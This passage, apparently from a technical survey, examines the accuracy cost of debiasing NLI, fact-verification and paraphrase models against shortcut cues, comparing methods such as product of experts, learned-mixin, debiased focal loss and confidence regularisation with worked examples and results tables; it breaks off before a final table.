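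Let Y be the label, E what the model gets from the evidence, and S the cue. The lowest average log loss any model can achieve from E alone is the entropy H(Y|E), which is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing E. With the cue as well, it is H(Y|E,S). Dropping the cue therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by

H(Y|E) − H(Y|E,S) = I(Y;S|E)

This difference is the conditional mutual information, or how much the cue reveals about the label beyond what E reveals. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, prove the equivalent result for adding a feature. They study how a system should choose which measurement to pay for next, such as a patient's lab test, rather than debiasing. *MinShap* (2026) includes a proof that dropping features causes no loss if and only if the label is independent of them given the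 remaining features.

A hypothesis-only score can't measure this cost, because it measures how much the cue reveals by itself. A model that compared premise and hypothesis perfectly would have almost no uncertainty left for the cue to reduce. For NLI, E in the formula has to mean what an imperfect model works out by comparing the sentences. If E meant the full text of both sentences, the cost would always be zero, because the word "not" is part of the hypothesis and E would already contain the cue. The cost of forbidding a shortcut should therefore shrink as models get better at comparing.

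A higher log loss doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Suppose half of all claims are supported and half refuted. Checking the evidence gives the right label 90% of the time, a cue in the wording gives it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent within each label. On average, the two disagree on 26 of every 100 claims, with the evidence right on 18 and the cue right on 8. The best rule is therefore to follow the evidence every time, so accuracy is 90% with or without the cue.

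With the cue, the model can adjust its confidence, to 97% when cue and evidence agree and 69% when they disagree. It loses this ability without the cue and is 90% sure of every prediction. The lowest achievable log loss rises from 0.364 to 0.469 bits, so I(Y;S|E) is about 0.105 bits.

A cue affects accuracy only if it changes some answers. In this example it never should, because the evidence is always the better guide.

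### When the evidence runs out

Now suppose that only 70% of claims come with useful evidence. On those, checking the evidence gives the right label 95% of the time. The other 30% have no evidence at all, and the cue is right 80% of the time throughout. A model that follows the evidence when it has some and the cue otherwise has an accuracy of

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 90.5%

Without the cue, it has to guess on the claims that lack evidence, and its accuracy is

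0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.5%

Suppose 30% of claims lack evidence, and on those claims the cue is right 80% of the time while guessing is right 50% of the time. Forbidding the cue then lowers accuracy by 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 9 percentage points. The drop is larger when more claims lack evidence or when the cue is more accurate relative to guessing.

If the cue's reliability falls to 50% in a new setting, both models score 81.5%, but the one that uses the cue still assigns 80% confidence to answers that are now right only half the time. If it falls to 20%, because the phrase that used to mark false claims now mostly marks true ones, the model that uses the cue scores 72.5%, nine points below the model that never learned it.

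Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that falling back on what is usually true is a central part of understanding language, because people leave most of the context unstated. When asked who the president of the United States is, a system should name the current one unless the context points to another year or a television drama. A system whose training data made every name equally likely couldn't default to the current president. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they see reason to keep models from learning as defaults.

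Gupta and colleagues observed this kind of loss in consistency training. On questions that a model got wrong without a cue, training reduced the influence of a cue naming the correct answer about as much as that of a cue naming a wrong one.

The calculation changes if the model may abstain. In the example, a model without the cue could abstain whenever it lacks evidence, giving 66.5 right answers and 3.5 wrong ones per 100 claims. Using the cue on the remaining 30 claims would add 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is less than four times the benefit of a right one. If the cue's reliability fell to 20%, using it would add 6 right answers and 24 wrong ones.

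Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that models rely on weak cues partly because they aren't penalized for guessing. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. In FEVER, a model can answer "not enough information" in such cases, so a model that labels an unsettled claim refuted because of its wording is wrong. The nine-point drop in accuracy applies to tasks where the model judges whether a claim is true, not to tasks where it judges what the evidence shows.

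A model might also keep the cue but check whether it still works. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) introduces a method that does this without labelled examples from the new setting. A predictor based on reliable features labels the new examples, and a second predictor uses those labels to learn how the cue now relates to the correct answer. The method corrects for errors in the labels before combining the two predictors. In the example above, cue and evidence agree on 77% of the claims that have evidence when the cue is 80% reliable, but on only 23% when it is 20% reliable. A model could detect the reversal from this fall in agreement, predict the opposite of what the cue suggests, and score 90.5% again.

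The method's guarantee requires the cue and the reliable features to be independent given the label. The example also assumes that the cue behaves the same way on claims with and without evidence. Neither condition is certain to hold in fact checking, where a confusing negation could mislead a model about both the wording and the evidence.

### When only the test rewards the cue

If the cue worked only on the test, losing the nine points would lower the model's score but not its ability. The formula can't distinguish the two because it describes whatever examples it is applied to. The difference depends on where the cue came from and whether it will still work when the model is in use. The link between "did not" and refuted claims in FEVER comes from annotators' habits, and there is no reason to expect the same link in politicians' claims.

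*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model of data collection to show why a larger sample doesn't correct the bias that creates a shortcut. Suppose half of all possible reviews containing the word "amazing" are positive. A person collecting reviews draws one at random. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, they discard it with probability r and draw again. In the resulting dataset, the expected share of reviews with "amazing" that are positive is 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews the same way brings the share closer to two thirds, and a model that has learned this association between "amazing" and positive reviews scores better on a test set collected that way.

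### What counts as spurious

Researchers call a cue's correlation with the label spurious when a model shouldn't rely on it, but they disagree about which correlations those are. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that in language understanding every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no word by itself makes any label more likely. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review from that word alone.

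To find departures from this ideal, they compare how often a word occurs with a label, p̂, with the proportion expected if the word were uninformative, p₀:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word appears, and p₀ is one third because SNLI has three labels. After correcting for the 28,000 words Gardner and colleagues tested, a word that goes with one label 40% of the time would count as an artifact once it had appeared roughly 1,200 times. The test therefore picks up common words that are only slightly associated with a label, such as "for" and "to" with neutral. When they gave an SNLI model single words as input, the average probability it predicted for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z-scores for that label than for words with low ones.

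Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose that in a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive sentiment. The sentiment of "the pizza was amazing" is invariant to replacing "pizza" with "movie", but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. In other reviews, "pizza" may well go with negative sentiment, but "amazing" is unlikely to.

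Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without being informative by itself. Suppose reviews come in four equally common forms: "is delicious", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Half the reviews with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious", yet changing either word flips the sentiment. Both words are uninformative only under this exact balance, which real text will almost never have. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations worth removing are those where a feature predicts the label but changing the feature wouldn't change the label. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, not just word counts.

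Schwartz and Stanovsky add that balancing single words wouldn't stop a model from memorising pairs such as "very good", which can mislead it in phrases like "not very good". But balancing every combination removes everything there is to learn. Their example is a rule that gives the label 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the label. To make the pairs uninformative as well, one would have to add each pair again with the opposite label, which would remove the rule from the data.

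*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes cues with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review has low values for both, so a model can safely ignore it. Negation in NLI often has high necessity and low sufficiency. Given the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but without "not" it wouldn't be. A model needs the word to label this pair correctly, but it shouldn't use the word without the rest of the sentence.

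Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction by training RoBERTa on MNLI examples with a given feature and testing it on examples without it, or the reverse. They balanced the labels in each group. When the feature was an irrelevant "!!" that they added to some hypotheses, accuracy was nearly the same on both groups. When it was word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, even though overlap didn't predict the label in its training data. They suggest that the two groups require different skills, because low-overlap entailments often need world knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold.

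These positions partly reflect different goals. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built only to sort film reviews should use "amazing", but they want data that test whether a machine understands language. Joshi and colleagues' distinction between irrelevant and necessary cues is more useful for predicting how much accuracy debiasing will sacrifice. Forbidding a necessary cue removes part of the evidence, whereas a model that gives up an irrelevant one loses little beyond the score it earned from biased tests.

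The same problem arises outside NLI. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the US military draft applies only to men, so a language model has to treat men and women differently to describe it correctly. Their results for ten models indicate that existing bias-reduction methods can backfire on such questions.

### Training examples that debiasing discards

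Many debiasing methods train a weak "bias model" only on the shortcut, then reduce the influence of the training examples it gets right. Utama and colleagues point out that this can effectively shrink the training set, because those examples then contribute little to the main model's training. In an NLI model debiased this way, they found that the loss of ordinary accuracy came largely from examples the shortcut could solve. Combining the model's predictions with the bias model's restored the original accuracy, but also the original poor performance on HANS.

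An improvement from adding the bias model doesn't establish that the main model had lost an ability. Adding it would help if the main model had learned too little from those examples, but it would also help if the shortcut often gave the right answer on the test.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) provide more direct evidence of waste in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They took validation examples that both an ordinary BERT and a bias model got right, and tested whether the two had used the same words. They deleted each word in turn and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. Two people then judged 1,000 of these comparisons, and the researchers used those judgments to set a threshold for calling the models' behaviour different.

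On 55% of MNLI examples, BERT and a hypothesis-only model were both right, but on about a third of these they relied on noticeably different words. In one example, the hypothesis-only model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. The proportion of such examples was similar in two of the other three comparisons and close to half in the last, which used FEVER and a very small version of BERT as the bias model. If the MNLI training data are similar, a method that discounts every example the hypothesis-only model gets right would discount about one in six training examples without good reason.

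That may be an overestimate because, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar note, BERT could have relied on different words but still been following another shortcut rather than the evidence. The overlap was also greatest on contradictions and refuted claims, where debiasing is most needed and BERT tended to rely on the same cues as the bias model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest discounting supported claims less than refuted ones.

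### Losing accuracy when the cue adds no information

A model trained on limited data can be less accurate without a cue, even when the cue adds nothing to the evidence and the best possible predictor would do just as well without it. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number by adding up weighted features.

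In their setting, a set of core features determines both the target and the cue with no noise. The model has more features than training examples (it is overparameterised), so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. They assume that training selects the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as some theoretical work on neural networks suggests.

The simplest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without the cue, the weights that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. With the cue, they are 1 for z₁, 0 for z₂ and 1 for s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. The model then predicts z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

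The training example contained no information about z₂, but the model gives z₂ a weight of α through the cue. Dropping the cue makes the model less accurate if α is 2, which is exactly the right weight, and more accurate if α is −2.

Balancing the data doesn't remove the problem. In another of Khani and Liang's examples, the target is z₁ + z₃ and the cue is z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. There are two training examples, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with targets of 1 and 0. The cue is 1 in both, so it can't predict the target, but the model gives it a weight of 1/3 anyway because that allows smaller weights elsewhere. The first two rows below are their test examples. The other two follow from the same trained weights:

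| Core features | Cue | Target | Prediction without cue | Prediction with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| (0, 0, 1, −2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (−1, 1, 1, −2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 |

Dropping the cue helps on the first pair of test examples and hurts on the second, although both pairs have the same cues and targets. Khani and Liang prove that this holds generally unless the target is just a multiple of the cue. The relation between cue and target is therefore not enough to predict whether dropping the cue will help. That also depends on the core features, particularly on combinations that the training data didn't cover.

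They then trained classifiers on three real or partly real datasets, with only 500 to 1,000 labelled examples each. In the first, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side. The model names the left digit, and the cue is the label of the right digit, which matches 90% of the time. In the second, the model judges whether a celebrity in a photo is wearing lipstick, and the cue is whether they are wearing earrings. In the third, the model detects toxic comments, and the cues are identity terms such as "gay" or "black".

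| Task | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Lipstick | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

These losses don't necessarily come from the mechanism in the theory. On the digits, dropping the cue lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% when the two labels matched, but raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% when they didn't. If half the test pairs had matched instead of 90%, the model without the cue would have been more accurate, at 79.5% compared with 75.0%. Much of the overall loss is therefore to be expected on a test where the shortcut usually works. However, the gap between the two models shrank as Khani and Liang added labelled digits, which gives the theory some support.

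Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled examples. The original model, which uses the cue, labels them, and a new model without access to the cue learns from those labels as well as the real ones. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the original by reconstructing the cue's contribution from the core features.

Self-training protects only against someone changing the cue. It doesn't necessarily make a model rely more on evidence, because in theory the new model copies the old one's mistakes too. In practice, the new model did better. On photos of people wearing earrings but no lipstick, it was right 59% of the time, about the same as the model trained without the cue, while the model with the cue was right 33% of the time.

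### Over-correction

A model that ignores a cue is different from one that has learned to do the opposite of what the cue suggests. The earlier example, in which 30% of claims lack evidence, shows how the two would score. All three models below follow the evidence when they have it, and differ only on the remaining claims:

| Cue's reliability on the test | Follows the cue | Ignores the cue | Does the opposite |
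|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| 20% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 90.5% |

The over-corrected model looks best on a challenge set where the cue is usually wrong, but on an ordinary test it loses twice as much accuracy as the model that ignores the cue. The table shows a best case for the over-corrected model, since a real one might also avoid the cue's answer when it has evidence for that answer.

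Utama and colleagues found signs of over-correction in models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. In the training data, which come from the website Quora, shared words are a strong cue that two questions are duplicates. The researchers tested the models on pairs that share most of their words whether or not they are duplicates. An ordinary BERT recognised 97% of the duplicates but only 10% of the non-duplicates. After the researchers debiased it with a method called product of experts, it recognised 71% of the duplicates and 50% of the non-duplicates. The average of the two rose from 53% to 60%, so the model was somewhat better at telling the pairs apart. But it also answered "not a duplicate" much more often, and it now missed more than a quarter of the duplicates.

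The same kind of debiasing doesn't always lower accuracy. In *UNMASK* (2026), product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from about 10% to 54% on one type of HANS pair, in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. Accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does follow stayed above 97%. The same was true of every other method except LEACE, which erases the cue from the model's internal representations. With LEACE, accuracy on those pairs was 72% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa.

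The training data may explain why product of experts did so much more harm on Quora. Utama and colleagues' word-overlap model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the Quora training examples, but on only 12% of MNLI's. Discounting the examples that the shortcut can solve therefore leaves far fewer Quora examples from which a model could learn that questions with the same words often mean the same thing.

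## Training that discounts examples a shortcut can solve

One family of debiasing methods keeps the same training data and model but changes how much the model learns from each example. These methods reduce the influence of examples that a shortcut can solve, so that more of the learning comes from examples where the shortcut fails. How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on how the method reduces that influence.

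### Reweighting claims by their phrases

The remedy that Schuster and colleagues tried on FEVER gives each training claim *i* an extra weight α*ᵢ*, so that it counts 1 + α*ᵢ* times. They choose the weights before training the model. For a phrase *j* and a label *c*, they define the remaining bias as a weighted share:

b(*j*, *c*) = total weight of claims with phrase *j* and label *c* / total weight of claims with phrase *j*

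They then look for the weights that minimise

Σ*ⱼ* max*_c* b(*j*, *c*) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term is smallest when every phrase is equally associated with all three labels, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. The model then trains as usual, with each claim's loss multiplied by 1 + αᵢ, and nothing needs to be removed afterwards.

As intended, the weights reduced the share of "did not" claims labelled refuted from 83% to 35%, and the share of "yet to" claims from 90% to 33%. But if the refuted "did not" claims keep a weight of 1, each of the other 17 in every 100 needs a weight of about nine to produce that 35%. A few unusual claims, including any that annotators mislabelled, then have a large influence on training.

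BERT's accuracy on supported and refuted claims fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on the ordinary development set and rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the symmetric set. ESIM, an older network without BERT's pre-training, gained about as much on the symmetric set (55.9% to 59.3%) but lost three times as much on the ordinary one (80.8% to 76.0%).

### Product of experts

Phrase weights can't deal with word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences. Most later methods replace the phrase counts with a bias model, which might take as input only the hypothesis, or only a few numbers such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

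In a product of experts, the bias model and the main model answer together during training. If the main model gives the labels probabilities p and the bias model gives them b, the combined prediction is

p′ = softmax(log p + log b)

This multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model so that p′ fits the labels. At test time, the main model answers without the bias model.

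For example, suppose the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the untrained main model gives each label 1/3. In ordinary training, the gradient on the main model's score for the correct label, which determines how strongly training raises that score, is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. In the product, the main model's equal probabilities leave the bias model's prediction unchanged, so p′ equals b and the gradient is only 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

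The method also increases the gradient from some examples. If the bias model assigns a probability of 0.90 to a wrong label and 0.05 to the correct one, the gradient is 0.95. Even after the main model has learned to assign 0.90 to the correct label by itself, the gradient is still 0.51, compared with 0.10 in ordinary training, because the main model has to outweigh the bias model's mistake.

### Learned-mixin and debiased focal loss

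A product of experts trusts the bias model equally on every example. Learned-mixin, a variant by Christopher Clark, Mark Yatskar and Luke Zettlemoyer, lets the main model decide how much to use it:

p′ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The main model computes a non-negative value g(x) for each example. In the case above, the gradient is 0.10 if g is 1, 0.32 if it is 0.5, and 0.67 if it is 0. The model could therefore avoid debiasing by setting g to zero everywhere, so the method adds a penalty when the scaled bias predictions are too close to uniform. Most challenge sets have no separate development data for choosing the size of this penalty. At test time, the method again uses only the main model's prediction.

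Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, propose a more direct method, debiased focal loss. It multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by a weight:

loss = −(1 − b*_y*)^γ log p*_y*

b*_y* and p*_y* are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model assign to the correct label. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives a simple form of reweighting that other researchers also use. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues normally set it to 2. They train the two models at the same time, without letting the bias model's errors affect any parts the models share, and then remove the bias model.

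This table shows the gradient on the correct label for an untrained main model:

| Bias model's probabilities, correct label first | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Debiased focal loss almost deletes the first example. Its effect on accuracy depended greatly on the main model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT and the older InferSent on SNLI with a hypothesis-only bias model, and tested them on the full test set and on its hard examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong:

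| Main model | Training | SNLI | SNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.2% | 68.9% |
| InferSent | Product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| InferSent | Debiased focal loss | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% |
| BERT | Product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% |
| BERT | Debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% |

About two thirds of SNLI's test examples are easy for a hypothesis-only classifier. From these scores, InferSent's accuracy on the easy examples must have fallen from about 92% to 74% when it was trained with debiased focal loss, while BERT's fell only from about 95% to 93%. InferSent ended up equally accurate on easy and hard examples, as one would expect if it had stopped using the shortcut and was mediocre at comparing sentences. This fits the earlier argument that forbidding a cue should reduce accuracy less as models get better at using the evidence.

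Increasing γ strengthens the discount, which raises accuracy on the challenge set but lowers ordinary accuracy. With γ at 2 and a bias model for word overlap, BERT scored 84.0% on MNLI and 69.3% on HANS. With γ at 3, it scored 82.8% and 72.0%. HANS has no development set, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues separately report the score tuned on its test data, to compare it with an earlier result that Clark and colleagues had tuned the same way. Choosing the strength of the discount on the challenge set gives a method an advantage it wouldn't have against an unknown shortcut.

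### Confidence regularisation

Utama and colleagues designed confidence regularisation to avoid the loss of training signal. They first train a teacher, an ordinary model of the same kind as the main one, and record its probabilities for every training example. They then make those probabilities less confident where the bias model does well, and train the main model to match the result. If p̂ is the teacher's prediction and β is the probability that the bias model gives the correct label, the target for label *j* is

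p̂*ⱼ*^(1−β) / Σ*ₖ* p̂*ₖ*^(1−β)

When β is 0, the target equals the teacher's prediction. As β approaches 1, the target approaches a third for every label. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each, and β is 0.8. Raising these to the power 0.2 gives 0.979 and 0.549, so the target for the correct label is 0.979 / (0.979 + 2 × 0.549), or about 0.47. The others are about 0.26 each. The main model needs neither the teacher nor the bias model at test time.

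The example still teaches the model something, mainly because the correct label remains the most likely one in the softened target. The first gradient is only 0.47 − 0.33 = 0.14, since an untrained model gives the correct label a probability of 0.33. But softening never changes the order of the labels unless β is exactly 1, so a main model that matched its targets perfectly would give the same answers as the teacher on the training data, with less confidence.

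A product of experts does not guarantee this. If the bias model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and the main model gives it 0.20 and the other two labels 0.40 each, the combined probability of the correct label is still 0.82. Training would treat this example as nearly solved, even though the main model alone would get it wrong.

### Accuracy on NLI and fact verification

Utama and colleagues compared the methods using the same BERT model and, for each task, the same bias model. They debiased the MNLI model against word overlap and the FEVER model against claim-only cues. The symmetric columns are for two versions of the test set. All scores are averages over five training runs, except those on the MNLI test set, which come from one run each:

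| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 61.1% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Phrase reweighting | – | – | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Learned-mixin | Slightly lower | 64.9% | 83.1% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7% | 69.1% | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |

Confidence regularisation matched the product of experts on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI, and it improved slightly on FEVER. Learned-mixin did worst on FEVER, where it lost 2.7 points, while gaining half a point on the second symmetric set. Differences of a point or so on the symmetric sets mean little, because the same method could vary by that much or more between runs.

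Some of the accuracy loss in these results must come from the way a method discounts examples, not just from giving up a shortcut that works on a biased test. If giving up the shortcut explained the whole loss, methods with similar gains on the symmetric set should have had similar losses on FEVER, but the losses ranged from 2.7 points to none. Even the best model scored only 66.5% on a symmetric set, so all of the models probably still relied heavily on the claims' wording. The table therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose by giving up the shortcut completely.

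Debiasing BERT against hypothesis-only cues in MNLI showed the tradeoff more clearly. Product of experts raised accuracy on the hard examples from 76.8% to 79.8% but lowered it on the ordinary development set from 84.3% to 83.5%. Learned-mixin scored 79.2% on the hard examples and 80.5% on the development set. Confidence regularisation avoided any loss on the development set, scoring 84.6%, but raised accuracy on the hard examples only to 78.3%.

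Part of the method's success also comes from training a model on a teacher's predictions, which often helps even without softening them. When Utama and colleagues used unsoftened predictions, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, about three of the eight points that the full method gained.

### Why restoring the bias model restores the accuracy

When Utama and colleagues added the bias model back after training, they restored accuracy on MNLI but lost the improvement on HANS. The formula for the product suggests why. Training fits the two models' combined prediction to the labels, not the main model's prediction alone. If training works perfectly, the combined prediction equals the true probability of each label given the input, so the main model's prediction must be that probability divided by the bias model's prediction, rescaled to add up to 1. Multiplying by the bias model's prediction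 again recovers the ordinary answer, including its reliance on the shortcut.

What the main model does without the bias model therefore depends on how well the bias model judges its own reliability. Take a two-label task and a group of claims for which the evidence is no help, and suppose the cue is right on 80% of them. If the bias model gives the cue's answer 80%, the main model learns 50% for each label, so it ignores the cue. If the bias model gives it 95%, the main model learns to give the cue's answer only 17%:

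(0.80 / 0.95) / (0.80 / 0.95 + 0.20 / 0.05) ≈ 0.17

An overconfident bias model trains the main model to predict against the cue. This is a risk in practice because both models usually train on the same examples, and a classifier tends to be overconfident on examples it has already seen. If the bias model instead gives the cue's answer a probability of only 60%, the main model still favors that answer, with a probability of 73%.

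### Over-correction on paraphrases

Over-correction was most obvious in the models trained on Quora's question pairs. The scores given earlier for product of experts came from PAWS, the challenge set of pairs that share most of their words. This table adds the other methods and the results on Quora's ordinary development set:

| Training | Quora duplicates | Quora non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
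|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Learned-mixin over-corrected about as much as product of experts. Both raised the average of the two PAWS scores to about 60%. This could mean that the models got better at telling duplicates from non-duplicates, or only that they became less likely to answer "duplicate".

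A standard calculation from signal detection theory can separate better recognition of paraphrases from a change in how readily the model answers "duplicate". It assumes that the model gives each pair a similarity score and answers "duplicate" above some threshold, and that the scores of duplicates and non-duplicates follow bell curves of equal width. The ordinary model's results imply that the centres of the two curves are 0.57 standard deviations apart. The distance is 0.55 for product of experts, 0.56 for learned-mixin and 0.49 for confidence regularisation. On this reading, none of the methods made BERT better at recognising paraphrases, and all mostly moved the threshold. Real scores may not follow these curves, but the higher average is weak evidence of better understanding.

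Confidence regularisation over-corrected the least, but it also had the smallest effect. Word overlap solves so many of the Quora training examples that most of the softened targets were close to uniform, and the model learned little from them about either kind of pair.

Many papers report only overall accuracy on PAWS, which hides the problem. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an overall score of 33.5% for ordinary BERT. Together with the separate scores above, this implies that roughly 27% of PAWS pairs are duplicates. A model that always answered "not a duplicate" would therefore score about 73%, well above the 57.4% of the best debiased model in the paper's comparison.

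Adding real examples helped more. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data and tested on the other 10,000. Ordinary BERT's overall accuracy rose to 71.6%, roughly the score for always answering "not a duplicate", while BERT trained with confidence regularisation reached 77.1%. Product of experts reached 93% on non-duplicates but lost much of its accuracy on duplicates.

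### Bias models that find the shortcut themselves

All the bias models so far required someone to know the shortcut in advance. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) instead use a weak learner, a model too small to learn much beyond shortcuts. They chose TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. They train it on the same full examples as the main model, then use it as the bias model in a product of experts.

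TinyBERT scored 67% on MNLI, and its mistakes suggest that it did so by using shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues categorized 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. It had predicted "contradiction" on 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and "entailment" on 51%, mostly with many words shared between premise and hypothesis. Linking negation to contradiction and word overlap to entailment are the two best-known MNLI shortcuts, and TinyBERT learned both without anyone specifying them.

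The researchers also planted a shortcut by putting a digit in front of each hypothesis in 20,000 training examples. The digit indicated the correct label with a probability they chose, and in the test it was random. When the digit was right at least 60% of the time in training, product of experts kept more of its accuracy than ordinary training did. But when the digit was right nearly all the time, the debiased model failed too, because there were almost no examples left from which it could learn anything else.

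On MNLI and HANS, the results were:

| Training | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% |
| Mixed loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% |

The mixed loss adds 0.3 times the ordinary loss to the product-of-experts loss. The added term penalises the main model when its own prediction is wrong, even if the bias model would have made up for the error. The mixed loss recovered much of the accuracy on MNLI and on the entailed pairs, but lost half the gain on the non-entailed pairs.

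Product of experts also over-corrected on some of these pairs. When the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, accuracy rose from 52% to 75% on non-entailed pairs but fell from almost 100% to 72% on entailed ones. The average of the two fell from 76% to 73%, but varied a lot between runs. The overall gain on HANS came from the other two types of pair.

Over-correction got much worse with a larger weak learner. When the weak learner had 41 million parameters, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, which is worse than guessing. Sanh and colleagues explain that a larger weak learner solves more examples confidently, so the main model learns mostly from the few that remain. A model of that size has also learned to compare sentences to some extent, so discounting the examples it can solve discounts part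 of the real task.

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, try to make the bias model more biased instead of changing its size. They observed that a classifier choosing among three labels learns shortcuts more slowly, and the real task sooner, than one answering a yes-or-no question. So they train a separate small classifier, called a bias expert, for each label. The contradiction expert, for example, decides only whether a pair is a contradiction.

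An auxiliary model assigns a probability q to each training example's correct label. To train the bias expert for a given label, examples with that label are weighted in proportion to q^α, and all others in proportion to (1 − q)^α. This emphasizes easy examples of the expert's own label and hard examples of the others, so that the expert learns the shortcuts for its own label but not those for other labels. The experts' combined predictions serve as b in a product of experts with a mixed loss.

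BERT trained this way scored 72.6% on HANS, up from 62.4%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 82.7%. On FEVER, it gained five points on the symmetric set and lost none on the ordinary set. Stopping the experts' training early weakened the debiasing but also reduced the loss on MNLI. After 10,000 steps, the main model scored 83.3% on MNLI and 71.0% on HANS. At the same MNLI accuracy, the mixed loss of Sanh and colleagues scored lower on HANS. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that such gains reduce accuracy on ordinary examples, and warn that in uses such as medical imaging this could mean more errors for the majority.

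### Repeating the FEVER experiments

Most of these scores come from researchers testing their own method. Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, reran two groups' code six times per method and found large differences from the published results. The table gives each method's FEVER and symmetric scores, with the change from ordinary BERT in the same experiment:

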